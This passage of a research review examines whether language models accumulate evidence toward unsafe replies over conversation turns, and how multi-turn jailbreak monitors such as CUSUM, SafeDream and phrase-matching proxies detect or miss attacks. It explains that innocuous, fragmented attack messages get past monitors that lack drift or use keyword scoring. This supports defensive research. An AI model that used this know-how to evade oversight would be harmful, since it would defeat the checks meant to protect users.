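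| User's previous message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

Johnson and Huo conclude that content matters but length alone does not. This result fits their theory, and they say they posted its chat version eleven months before the logs became public. The result fits a running sum less well, because the longer of two conversations with the same share of undesirable content contains more of it, and a sum would therefore predict a higher risk. The lack of a length effect looks more like a running average, or a sum in which earlier content quickly loses weight.

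The link between earlier and later content may not be causal either. A user who keeps returning to a delusion would get undesirable replies early and late, even if the early replies had no influence on the later ones. Undesirable replies clustered within conversations more than expected by chance, but the correlation between consecutive replies was only 0.09. An absorbing bound should produce long unbroken runs of undesirable replies and a much higher correlation. The test also used message labels rather than activations, so it provides little evidence about the proposed mechanism.

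The same paper includes an equation that does carry noise forward from step to step:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + λxₙ(1 − ρxₙ) + ηₙ

Here λ sets how strongly x reinforces itself, ρ limits its growth and η is noise. The equation describes an accumulator with state-dependent drift and no absorbing bound. It is hard to reconcile with the tipping formula, which predicts delayed shifts even without noise. In this equation, if λ is positive and there is no noise, a negative x stays negative. Johnson and Huo checked the equation by raising the sampling randomness in Pythia-12B and Llama 3.1 70B and classifying how repetitive the output became, which does not test how unsafe replies develop.

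In October 2026, Europa Press reported in *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* that physicists at George Washington University, where Johnson and Huo work, had published a formula of this kind in the journal *Patterns*.

### Severity as a diffusion

The theory closest to the accumulation hypothesis is the one in Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*. It describes the severity of a model's text, such as its toxicity, by a number x between 0 and 1:

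dx = [αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ] dt + σ(x) dW

The parameter α measures how strongly harmful text leads to more of it, β how strongly safety training counteracts this, and γ how often harmful content arises unprompted. The text counts as harmful once x reaches a threshold. This is a true accumulator, with noise, a total that carries over and that threshold, but Carson did not fit it to any data.

The equation does not support Carson's argument that the model changes abruptly from self-correcting to runaway behavior when α exceeds β. With γ at zero and no noise, the drift is zero at x = 0 and at x = α/(α + β), and only the second point is stable. As α goes from 10% below β to 10% above it, the stable level rises only from 0.47 to 0.52. Severity would settle near a level that changes smoothly, as it does with a leak, and failure would depend on how far the threshold is above that level.

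In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded activations after each sentence of about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight models. They described how the activations change with an equation in which the activations drift in one of four ways, called regimes, and switch between regimes at random. On new examples, the equation explained 68% of the variance in the next sentence's activations, compared with 51% for an equation with a single regime.

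A second experiment inserted misinformation into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B and measured the probability that the model would call the false claim true. In most runs, this probability stayed near 0 or moved sharply to near 1. In some, it stayed low at first and then rose suddenly. With three regimes, the equation was 88% accurate for Llama and 85% accurate for Gemma in predicting whether the model would end up accepting the claim.

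The activations carry over from one sentence to the next, but the switch between regimes does not depend on a running total reaching a threshold. In the basic equation, the probability of a switch depends only on the current regime. The theory is therefore an alternative to accumulation, but the sharp changes in probability are not enough to decide between the two. As with many-shot prompts, steady accumulation could also produce them, because probability follows an S-shaped curve as log-odds rise. If a model's log-odds rose steadily from −12 to +12 over 48 sentences, its probability would be between 20% and 80% for fewer than six of them.

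### Ramps and steps

Neuroscientists faced a related problem when they recorded neurons in monkeys deciding which way a field of dots was moving. Averaged over many trials, the firing rates of some neurons climbed smoothly toward the decision, as they would if the neurons were accumulating evidence. But the average would also climb smoothly if a neuron's firing rate jumped once in each trial, at a different moment each time.

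The same can happen with conversations. Suppose an internal signal goes from 0 to 10 over ten turns. In one group of conversations, it rises by 1 per turn, with random variation of 0.5. In the other, it jumps from 0 to 10 at a single turn, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. The averages are identical, but the spread between conversations is very different:

| Turn | Average signal in both groups | Standard deviation with ramps | Standard deviation with steps |
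|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 0 |

At turn 5, every conversation in the first group is somewhere near 5, while none in the second group is.

The spread isn't always enough to identify steps, because ramps that rise at different speeds also spread out. Researchers therefore have to compare how well a ramp and a step fit each conversation's path. Aligning conversations at the unsafe reply also helps, since a ramp should begin well before it. But if the jump comes a varying number of turns before that reply, the average of the aligned paths will still look smooth.

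A sudden change in the average is easier to interpret, because jumps at different times in different conversations cannot produce it. The large fall that Li and colleagues found at turn one therefore probably reflects a change in most conversations, caused by the attack's opening. The small decline afterward could be gradual or could come from a few late, sudden drops. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by plotting their five attacks separately, but their curves show the effect of adding more history to a finished conversation, not how the signal changed as the conversation unfolded.

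Language models should be easier to study than monkeys in this respect. A neuroscientist has to estimate a firing rate from a few irregular spikes in a trial that never repeats exactly, but a researcher can read every activation in an open-weight model and rerun the same conversation from any turn.

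## Thinking length as a response time

Much of the evidence for the diffusion model in people comes from response times, which have no exact equivalent in language models. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the choice is easy or close, so the delay before a reply mostly reflects the hardware, the number of other users and the length of the text. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six models on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. GPT-4o, which answers without thinking first, took a median of 0.2 seconds whether right or wrong. OpenAI's o3 took 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. It writes out reasoning before it answers, so the extra half second probably comes from extra tokens.

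That makes thinking length, the number of reasoning tokens before the answer, a better candidate. Another is the point in the reasoning where the answer stops changing. Both measure time within a turn, while turns to failure measures time across turns, and the two may follow different processes. A diffusion process could describe how a model arrives at each reply even if no evidence builds up between replies, and evidence could build up over thirty turns in a model that produces no reasoning tokens before it answers.

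### Counting letters across turns

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) is the closest direct test of accumulation across turns, though its task contains nothing harmful. The researchers showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per conversational turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the main experiment, they filled in each model's reply as "WAIT" after every letter except the last. Each model then answered the question twice from the same history, once directly and once after thinking. A typical sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other.

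A running total solves this task perfectly:

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ

Here x is +1 for one target, −1 for the other and 0 for any other letter. The sign of the final total gives the answer. To find out which letters actually influenced the models, Xue and colleagues fitted a weight w to each position:

y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + error

The outcome y measures how strongly the model prefers one target over the other at the end, and b is a constant. A perfect counter would give every position the same weight.

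The direct answers were about as accurate as guessing, and slightly less accurate in five of the seven conditions. Their weights on the letters were far from equal, with a small bump at the first letter, very little weight in the middle and a steep rise at the end. Thinking improved the answers and made the weights nearly equal. In most of the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes rechecked them.

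In every model, thinking length grew markedly with the number of letters. It fell only a little when one target had a bigger lead, and extra letters to ignore made little difference. The 60-letter sequences had a lead of six letters and the 20-letter ones a lead of two, so the models thought longer about the sequences with the larger lead. That looks more like the time needed to reread a list than to make a close decision. The averages include runs that hit the 4,096-token limit, which could hide some of the effect of difficulty.

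### Why a bound would favor early letters

A diffusion model with absorbing bounds predicts that early letters matter more on average, because later letters can't change the choice once the total reaches a bound. The direct answers show the opposite weighting. If each letter was equally likely to be either target, and a language model settled on an answer as soon as one target led by three, it would settle within three letters in 25% of sequences, within nine in 68% and within 19 in more than 92%. The last of 20 letters could therefore affect fewer than 8% of the answers.

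Plain addition without a bound weights all letters equally, and a leak gives more weight to recent ones. With a leak of 10% per turn, the first of 40 letters would keep less than 2% of its original weight. The direct answers therefore resemble a leaky total more than a bounded one, although a leak wouldn't explain the small bump at the start. Xue and colleagues don't call the weights a measure of leak, because a model that barely registered the early letters would produce the same curve as one that registered them and then lost them.

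In a second experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without thinking, and could answer whenever they liked. The number of letters they saw before answering is a real decision time across turns, but it varied little because the models waited for all 20 letters in about 88% of games. Waiting carried no penalty, so this doesn't rule out a bound. Although the models learned after each game whether they had been right, over the ten games their answers got worse, their confidence rose, and they gave even more weight to the last letter.

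### A total built only on demand

Xue and colleagues conclude that thinking probably constructs a count that the direct answers lack. They didn't look for a hidden count in the activations, so thinking may instead only make an existing count easier to use. They cite Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who found that a commercial model keeps an internal count of characters to predict line breaks. The seven models were also fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token.

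If a model builds the total only when a question calls for it, nothing moves toward a bound between turns. The text still accumulates, so the rebuilt total can rise from turn to turn, and the number of turns to failure could still look like the result of a diffusion process. But the same history could produce different totals, because a direct reply would depend mostly on the latest messages, while a reply after thinking would depend on the whole conversation.

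This might help explain why turning on reasoning protected Grok 4.1 Fast much more in Cisco's multi-turn tests than in its single-turn tests. But this result comes from one model, and the single-turn and multi-turn tests used different attacks.

But a model can think about the whole text without judging whether it is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests that appeared word for word in a long text with ones that the model had to piece together from fragments. When the request was explicit, 100% of replies were safe with no added text and 95% were safe in a context of 64,000 tokens. Replies were less safe when the model had to infer the request, and longer contexts widened the gap. So a model can combine scattered information well enough to answer a request without recognizing that it should refuse.

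### The opposite bias in another task

Models that think little do not always give recent evidence more weight. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models look for a biased button among four. The biased button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players chose which button to press for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the one they thought was biased. This task separates skill at gathering evidence from skill at using it.

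Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter, β, to describe how players weighted evidence from different rounds. When β is zero, all rounds count equally. When β is positive, evidence from round u has the weight exp(−β(t − u)) at round t, so older evidence counts less. At β = 0.2, evidence from ten rounds ago keeps 14% of its weight. When β is negative, the weight is exp(β(u − 1)), so the earliest evidence counts most. At β = −0.2, evidence from round 11 has 14% of the weight of evidence from round 1.

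The best players had a β close to zero, and more reasoning usually moved models toward it. In eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, high effort reduced the success lost to poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the success lost to poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. This agrees with the letter study's finding that thinking evens out the weights.

The studies differ on what happens without much thinking. In one game that Guiomar and colleagues examined closely, the evidence shifted from button C to button A at about round 11. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b stuck with C, and its activations stayed near those associated with C. At high effort, its activations moved to those associated with A within about three rounds. An absorbing bound would make a model stick with early evidence, but so would giving early evidence more weight. The fitted model has no bound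 and converts the weighted total into a graded probability for each button.

The button task is also a reason to be careful with token counts. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on choosing buttons and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, yet its final answers improved more than its button choices did.

### Thinking length and human response times

The McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* describes an MIT experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem. De Varda measured people's times in milliseconds but the models' effort in tokens, because a model's processing time depends too much on hardware. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the average correlation between people's times and the models' token counts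 was 0.57 across problems of the same kind and 0.97 across kinds of problem.

These correlations support thinking length as a measure of how much work a problem takes, but they provide much less support for a diffusion, because a sum with more digits needs more steps even if no step involves a close decision. Critics have asked whether models have merely learned to write more about problems that look hard. Hu and Wang cite Vankov and colleagues (2026), who found long reasoning even for "2 + 2". But in Hu and Wang's own tests, harder arithmetic led to more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a general habit of wordiness wouldn't explain.

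Hu and Wang also varied the reasoning effort setting on two GPT-OSS models. If this setting moved the bounds of a diffusion process, higher effort should lengthen the thinking, just as people take longer when told to be careful. But thinking length hardly changed on arithmetic. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting caps thinking length, and that the models seldom reach the cap on easy problems. This probably isn't true of every task, because the same kind of setting changed the results in the button game a lot.

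A better test uses choices with no right answer and a fixed amount to read. Davidson (2025, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*) gave 1,854 people and six reasoning models pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The correlation between people's times and the models' thinking lengths was 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 after Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs.

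This is the closest existing result to the prediction that thinking should be longest when the choice is near 50%, but the models were judging other people's posts, not deciding whether to refuse a request. Davidson varied how similar the posts were but did not measure how close each model's choices were to an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summaries mentioned replies and like counts more often when the slurs matched, so the extra tokens may come from checking more features rather than from slower evidence accumulation.

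### When the answer settles

Thinking length would be a poor response time if models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, checked by stopping the reasoning after each sentence and forcing an answer. Overall, the answer of Qwen3-4B changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. These are its results by task, after the researchers smoothed out brief flips:

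| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% | 867 | 43% |
| Numerical answers | 24% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 856 | 57% |

In a diffusion model, everything after the last change counts as non-decision time. In people, this is a fairly small and steady part of the response time. Here it is about half the total and varies by a factor of 11 between tasks, so a difference in thinking length may have nothing to do with the decision.

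The settling point avoids that problem but is hard to locate. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B briefly switched to another answer and back about twice per question. Without smoothing, the last switch came later, and only 555 tokens followed it. The switches are compatible with an accumulator, since a noisy total near zero changes sign often. An absorbing bound implies that the switches stop once the total reaches it, but none of these measurements test that directly.

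Refusals seem to settle even earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first thinking token of four open-weight models. The classifier predicted eventual refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and sampled several final replies. They measured disagreement among the replies as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1. The average was below 0.2, which is about the score when 5% of replies differ from the rest.

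The later reasoning often looks like deliberation, with 15–34% of the reasoning texts swinging at least once between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying. But 71–92% of those swings had no significant effect on the reply, and about three quarters came when the outcome was already nearly certain. For most requests, then, the prompt appears to start the decision close to one of the bounds, so the thinking has little effect on the outcome.

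Averages over many requests can hide the close cases, which are the ones a diffusion model is meant to explain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* selected prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on the reasoning it wrote. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the outcome usually settled within the first few sentences. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, it settled gradually over the whole text. Several individual examples were also gradual, so the pattern isn't only an effect of averaging sudden jumps. This is the best available hint of accumulation toward a refusal, but it covers only a single turn.

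### Testing refusals

If a diffusion with two bounds, refusal and compliance, describes what happens within a turn, thinking should be longest for requests that the model answers about half the time. In the earlier numerical example, a choice with a 50% chance of either outcome took about twice as long as one with a 98% chance. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) partly supports this prediction, though it compares topics rather than compliance rates. In one safety-trained model, reasoning was shortest for requests to write hate speech and longest for more ambiguous requests, such as those for advice that calls for a professional.

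Other data suggest that length may depend on which decision the model reaches. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that models consistently wrote longer responses to harmless prompts than to harmful ones. Both kinds of prompt should be easy to decide, so a diffusion that starts midway between the bounds does not explain the gap. A simpler possible explanation is that a model plans its answer in the reasoning when it is going to help, while a refusal needs no plan. Another is that the responses to harmful prompts came from models that the researchers had steered toward refusing.

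A cleaner test would repeat one borderline request many times and compare the runs that end in refusal with those that end in compliance. If the process starts midway between refusal and compliance and the drift is constant, both groups should take equally long to settle. A start closer to refusal would make the refusals faster. Researchers should measure thinking only up to the settling point, because total length also includes planning the answer. They should also compare conversations of equal length, since the letter study suggests that thinking gets longer simply because there is more to reread.

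The diffusion model also predicts a skewed distribution of thinking lengths, with many short runs and a few very long ones. Skew alone is weak evidence, because reasoning that had the same small chance of ending after every sentence would be skewed too. More specifically, the diffusion model predicts that weaker drift stretches the long runs much more than the short ones. Repetitive loops in the reasoning could distort a test of this prediction. A single diffusion with fixed bounds has one peak, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found two peaks in thinking length, near 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for ordinary sentences that served as controls in a language test. It describes R1 getting stuck going back and forth between answers, sometimes in identical words.

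Finally, a limit on thinking should act like bounds that are closer together. The model's choices would move toward 50%, but the more likely outcome would stay the same if the path starts midway between the bounds. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that cutting the reasoning short made poorly aligned models refuse more often. Since these models usually comply, the increase could be a move toward 50%, but it could also occur because reasoning steadily pushes them toward compliance.

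Ri and colleagues' results favor the second explanation. They compared each model with thinking on and off, using 32 replies per request in each setting. Thinking changed the majority outcome for 3–30% of requests. Moving the bounds alone shouldn't do that, although some of the changes near an even split must be due to chance. Each model's changes also leaned in one direction. With thinking on, three of the four models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. This looks like a change in drift or starting point. Adding a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning similarly shifted Olmo-3-7B-Think toward refusal. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

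## Monitors that add up evidence across turns

A monitoring program can be designed to accumulate evidence whether or not the language model in the conversation does, so the monitor's success would not support the accumulation hypothesis.

### Wald's thresholds

A monitor can apply Wald's test by treating each turn as an observation and comparing two hypotheses, that the conversation is an attack and that it is harmless. The thresholds follow from the error rates that the developers will accept. If α is the rate of false alarms and β is the rate of missed attacks, they are approximately:

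upper = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower = ln(β/(1 − α))

For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the upper threshold is ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5, and the lower is ln(0.10/0.99), or about −2.3. The upper threshold is the logarithm of 90 because an attack should be 90 times as likely as a harmless conversation to end there (90% versus 1%).

If every turn is three times as probable in an attack as in a harmless conversation, each adds ln 3, or 1.1, to the total, and the alarm comes at the fifth turn. Allowing only 0.1% false alarms raises the threshold to 6.8 and delays the alarm to the seventh turn. If every turn is half as probable in an attack, the total falls below the lower threshold at the fourth turn, and the monitor classifies the conversation as harmless.

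Wald's test stops once it declares a conversation safe, which is a weakness in a chat because an attack can begin midway. Suppose ten harmless turns that each add −0.5 are followed by an attack whose turns each add 1.1. The test clears the conversation at turn five and stops, so it misses the attack. If it kept counting, the total would be −5 when the attack began, and the attack would take nine turns to reach the upper threshold instead of the five it would take from zero.

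### Restarting from zero

CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954, solves this problem by never letting the total fall below zero. The total is therefore at or slightly above zero when an attack begins, however long the harmless opening lasts. CUSUM has no lower threshold, so the monitor never clears a conversation as safe.

A drawback of CUSUM is that any harmless conversation would eventually set off a false alarm if it went on forever. Developers therefore choose the threshold by the average number of harmless turns before a false alarm. For a given average, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change if the turns are independent and the evidence tends to fall in harmless conversations and rise during attacks, although both conditions are doubtful in a conversation.

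### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, a paper from April 2026, built a CUSUM monitor that tries to raise the alarm before the language model complies. After each user message, and before the reply, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B processes the conversation so far. The monitor takes activations from one layer, including their projections onto five directions related to refusal, and a small network converts them into a risk r between 0 and 1. The next steps are:

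Λₜ = ln(rₜ/(1 − rₜ))

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

The first line converts the risk at turn t into log-odds. The second subtracts a baseline κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, from the log-odds at turn t and adds the result to the total G, which starts at zero. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold A.

Suppose that κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and A is 5:

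| Turn | Risk | Log-odds | Log-odds minus κ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 2.15 | 4.62 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 2.59 | 7.22 |

The alarm comes at turn 5, although no turn had a risk of 0.5 or more.

SafeDream can also raise the alarm while the total is still below A. Once the total passes a set fraction of A, another small network forecasts the next three turns, eight times with messages drawn from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the total ends much higher with the attack messages than with the harmless ones, the monitor treats the conversation as vulnerable and raises the alarm.

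Yan and colleagues tested the monitor on three sets of attacks, each paired with harmless conversations on the same topics. Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flagged, and the lead is how many turns the alarm came before the first unsafe reply:

| Test set | Recall | False positives | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
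| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

Five existing monitors that evaluate each turn separately had average leads between −0.07 and −0.89, so they tended to flag problems too late. At least one of them, WildGuard, was set to evaluate the replies, so it could not have given advance warning.

CUSUM contributed less to these results than the forecasts did. Without the forecasts, recall on XGuard-Train fell to 75.4% and the lead halved to 0.53 turns. Without CUSUM, recall rose to 93.8% and the lead to 1.49 turns, but false positives rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. CUSUM therefore made the monitor slower and more selective, and a stricter threshold on the risk at each turn might have had much the same effect.

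The contribution may be small partly because the risk at each turn already reflects the whole conversation up to that point, so adding these risks counts old evidence again. If one suspicious opening message raised the risk to 0.20 and nothing later changed it, the total in the example above would grow by 1.61 every turn and set off the alarm at turn 4. The terms are far from independent, and their sum partly measures how long the suspicion has lasted.

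The choice of κ could also cause trouble in long chats. If κ equals the average evidence per turn in harmless conversations, their totals have no drift, but because a total can't go below zero, random variation gradually pushes it up. If the evidence varied independently from turn to turn with a standard deviation of 1, a harmless conversation would reach a total of 5 after about 38 turns on average. Subtracting another 0.5 per turn would extend that to about 930 turns but would slow detection. Conversations in XGuard-Train average about five turns, too few to reveal the problem.

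SafeDream also needs access to a model's activations, and all the experiments used one small model.

### Scoring persistence without a language model

Many companies route chatbot traffic through a proxy, a program that can block a request before it reaches the model. Calling a second language model for every request would add cost and delay, so some proxies only search for suspicious phrases. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes a way to combine the results of these searches across several turns.

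Averaging them doesn't work. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one turn and after twenty, so a persistent attack never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll instead starts from the highest score of any turn and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

The categories are types of suspicious phrases, such as claims of authority or attempts to change the model's role. The bonuses are 0.2 for scores that keep rising and 0.7 for messages that nearly repeat each other. The proxy blocks the request when the score is 0.7 or above. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category now reach 0.95, while a single match worth 0.3 among four turns reaches 0.41.

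Despite its name, the formula accumulates very little evidence. The share of matching turns is an average, so four matches in four turns score the same as twenty in twenty, unless a bonus applies. Harmless turns lower this share, a problem that CUSUM avoids. Harmless openings lowered the scores of 15 of the 54 attacks that the formula missed.

On 10,654 conversations, the formula had 90.8% recall and a 1.2% false positive rate. The false positive rate is fairly credible because the harmless conversations were mostly real ChatGPT chats. The recall is less credible because a program assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences that belonged to the formula's own categories. Corll also tried two sets of attacks in innocuous language, and the formula detected none of them. He excluded these attacks from the results as outside the scope of phrase matching.

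### When attacks are rare

In Corll's test, 81.5% of the alarms were correct, but attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer in an ordinary product. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 conversations the formula would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 1,200 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

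At the same base rate, if SafeDream performed as it did on XGuard-Train, about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The share would be even lower for the survival-based monitor that warns of wrong answers, which flagged 19% of the conversations that never failed. A monitor with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct.

Log-odds show how much evidence a rare event requires. A probability of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to log-odds of −6.9. Evidence that just reaches Wald's upper threshold adds 4.5, which raises the log-odds to −2.4, or a probability of about 8%. The accumulated evidence would have to reach 6.9 before an attack became as likely as not.

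A 7% success rate may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check. But if the alarm blocks the user, most of the people blocked will have done nothing wrong, which harms them in the same way as over-refusal.

### A monitor that missed most attacks

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tested CUSUM on 6,000 conversations with six open-weight models. Each conversation was an attack that divided a harmful goal among four polite messages. The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak, a recall of 12.11%, and 523 of the 3,474 that did not, or 15.1%.

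Only 36.9% of the alarms were therefore correct. Choosing conversations at random would have been right 42.1% of the time, the share that ended in a jailbreak. The alarm rate also did not track how often each model failed. DeepSeek-R1 failed in 75.7% of its conversations and Gemma 4 in 21.0%, but the monitor flagged 12.7% of DeepSeek's conversations and 26.8% of Gemma's.

Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of drift, meaning that the evidence didn't tend to rise during an attack. Each message looked harmless by itself, so CUSUM had nothing to accumulate. They argue that the failure doesn't contradict the proof that CUSUM detects changes quickly, because the proof assumes such a rise.

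The audit is weaker evidence against the monitor than it first appears. The 3,474 other conversations seem to be failed attacks rather than ordinary chats, so many of the "false" alarms may have correctly identified an attempt. The 15.1% figure therefore doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless users. Openly harmful wording might also both set off the monitor and make the model refuse, which could explain why alarms were more common when the attack failed.

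Half the conversations used a keyword scorer and half used a language model, but the paper reports only the combined results. It also describes the monitor as checking the whole conversation so far, but describes the scorer that supplies its evidence as scoring single turns. The results are strong evidence that CUSUM can fail on this kind of attack, but they don't show how well a capable language model would do if it scored the full history.

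### What adding can and cannot do

Adding scores helps when each one contains a little information. Suppose that harmless turns have an average score of 0, attack turns have an average of 0.5, and both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. After n turns, the average totals differ by 0.5n, but the standard deviation of each total is only √n, so the two groups become easier to separate. The next table shows the recall if the threshold always allows 1% false positives:

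| Turns | Attack turns average 0.5 | Attack turns average 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 9% | 1% |
| 16 | 37% | 1% |
| 36 | 75% | 1% |

In the last column, the scores have the same distribution in attacks and in harmless conversations. Each turn's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so its logarithm is zero and the total stays at zero. A longer conversation or a different threshold can't help, because the monitor will always flag the same share of harmless conversations as of attacks.

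The text may still contain the missing information if the harm lies in the combination of messages. Suppose each of two messages is about topic A or topic B, and attacks use the same topic twice while harmless conversations use both. If each topic is equally common in each position, neither message alone indicates whether the conversation is an attack, but the two together identify every attack. A scorer that processes the messages separately loses this information before it adds the scores.

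Similarly, in Yan and colleagues' experiments on XGuard-Train, a network that considered each turn's features separately had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, while one that combined the turns in order reached 0.91. When the researchers shuffled the turns, the second network's AUC fell to 0.63, so much of the useful information was in the order of the turns.

The quality of the scores may also explain why SafeDream detected 89.7% of the attacks in SafeMTData and Corll's formula detected none. SafeMTData is one of the two innocuously worded sets that he excluded. His phrase search found no matches in it, so no choice of weights could have fixed the formula.

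### Scoring the whole history

The obvious remedy is to score the whole conversation again after every message. Qiu and Li (2026) tested this change on its own in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. Their detector checks whether a text is closer to typical harmful examples or typical harmless ones. They ran it on 896 conversations in which the attacks used word-substitution codes and spread their instructions over several messages. When the detector received all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest, false positives fell from 51.2% to 22.0% and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%.

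History did not help every detector, though. A second classifier based on the same text representations flagged every conversation, whichever kind of input it received, because its threshold had been set on complete prompts and was much too low for conversations in progress.

Checking after every message also gives a monitor more chances to flag a harmless conversation. On single prompts that contained the same requests in full, Qiu and Li's detector had 11.0% false positives, half its rate in conversations, but it missed 9.9% of attacks, more than it missed in conversations. The comparison is rough because the texts differed, but flagging a conversation after any positive check should increase false positives and reduce missed attacks.

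Even with the full history, some monitors make poor use of it. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, compared several on 14,038 conversations. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company, and the last row is their own model:

| Monitor | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
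| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three judgments | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Trained classifier, average of all turns | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Trained classifier, relations between turns | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Giving Llama the whole conversation hardly improved its results. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both classifiers represent single turns with the same kind of network and differ mainly in how they combine the turns. Averaging the turns lowered recall by 16.5 points, even though each turn was represented by hundreds of numbers rather than one score.

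The trained classifiers had an advantage over Claude because they learned from 98,626 conversations with similar kinds of attack. Hu and colleagues removed close duplicates between the training and test sets, but that doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a new strategy. They also scored conversations only up to the last user message, so the results give little evidence of how early the classifiers would raise an alarm.

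Performance on artificial conversations may not carry over to human attackers. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) found that three language models given the full transcript separated artificial attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly. On attacks written by people, Llama Guard 3's AUC fell to 0.695, while the AUC of Qwen3Guard, another of the three, stayed at 0.997. But the human attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so differences in style could have made them easier to tell apart.

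Mishra and colleagues also tried a fixed weighted sum of three signals: change of topic, the amount of sensitive information disclosed and a decline in refusals. Its AUC was only about 0.60 on conversations of equal length. When lengths differ, a monitor that adds up scores can succeed just by counting turns. In the CoSafe dataset, every attack has three user messages and every harmless conversation has one, so length alone gives a perfect AUC.

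*THRD* combines both approaches. It rates the latest message from 1 to 5, then adds risk if a language model judges the history malicious or the previous reply potentially useful for causing harm. The history counts less when the latest message has a high rating. Across two attacks and two small models, this reduced attack success rates from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 2.8 percentage points. More than 70% of the attacks became detectable only at the second turn or later.

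Some of that protection probably comes from making refusals persist, so the attacker gets no more chances after a refusal. With this rule, the developers built in an absorbing bound at refusal instead of compliance.

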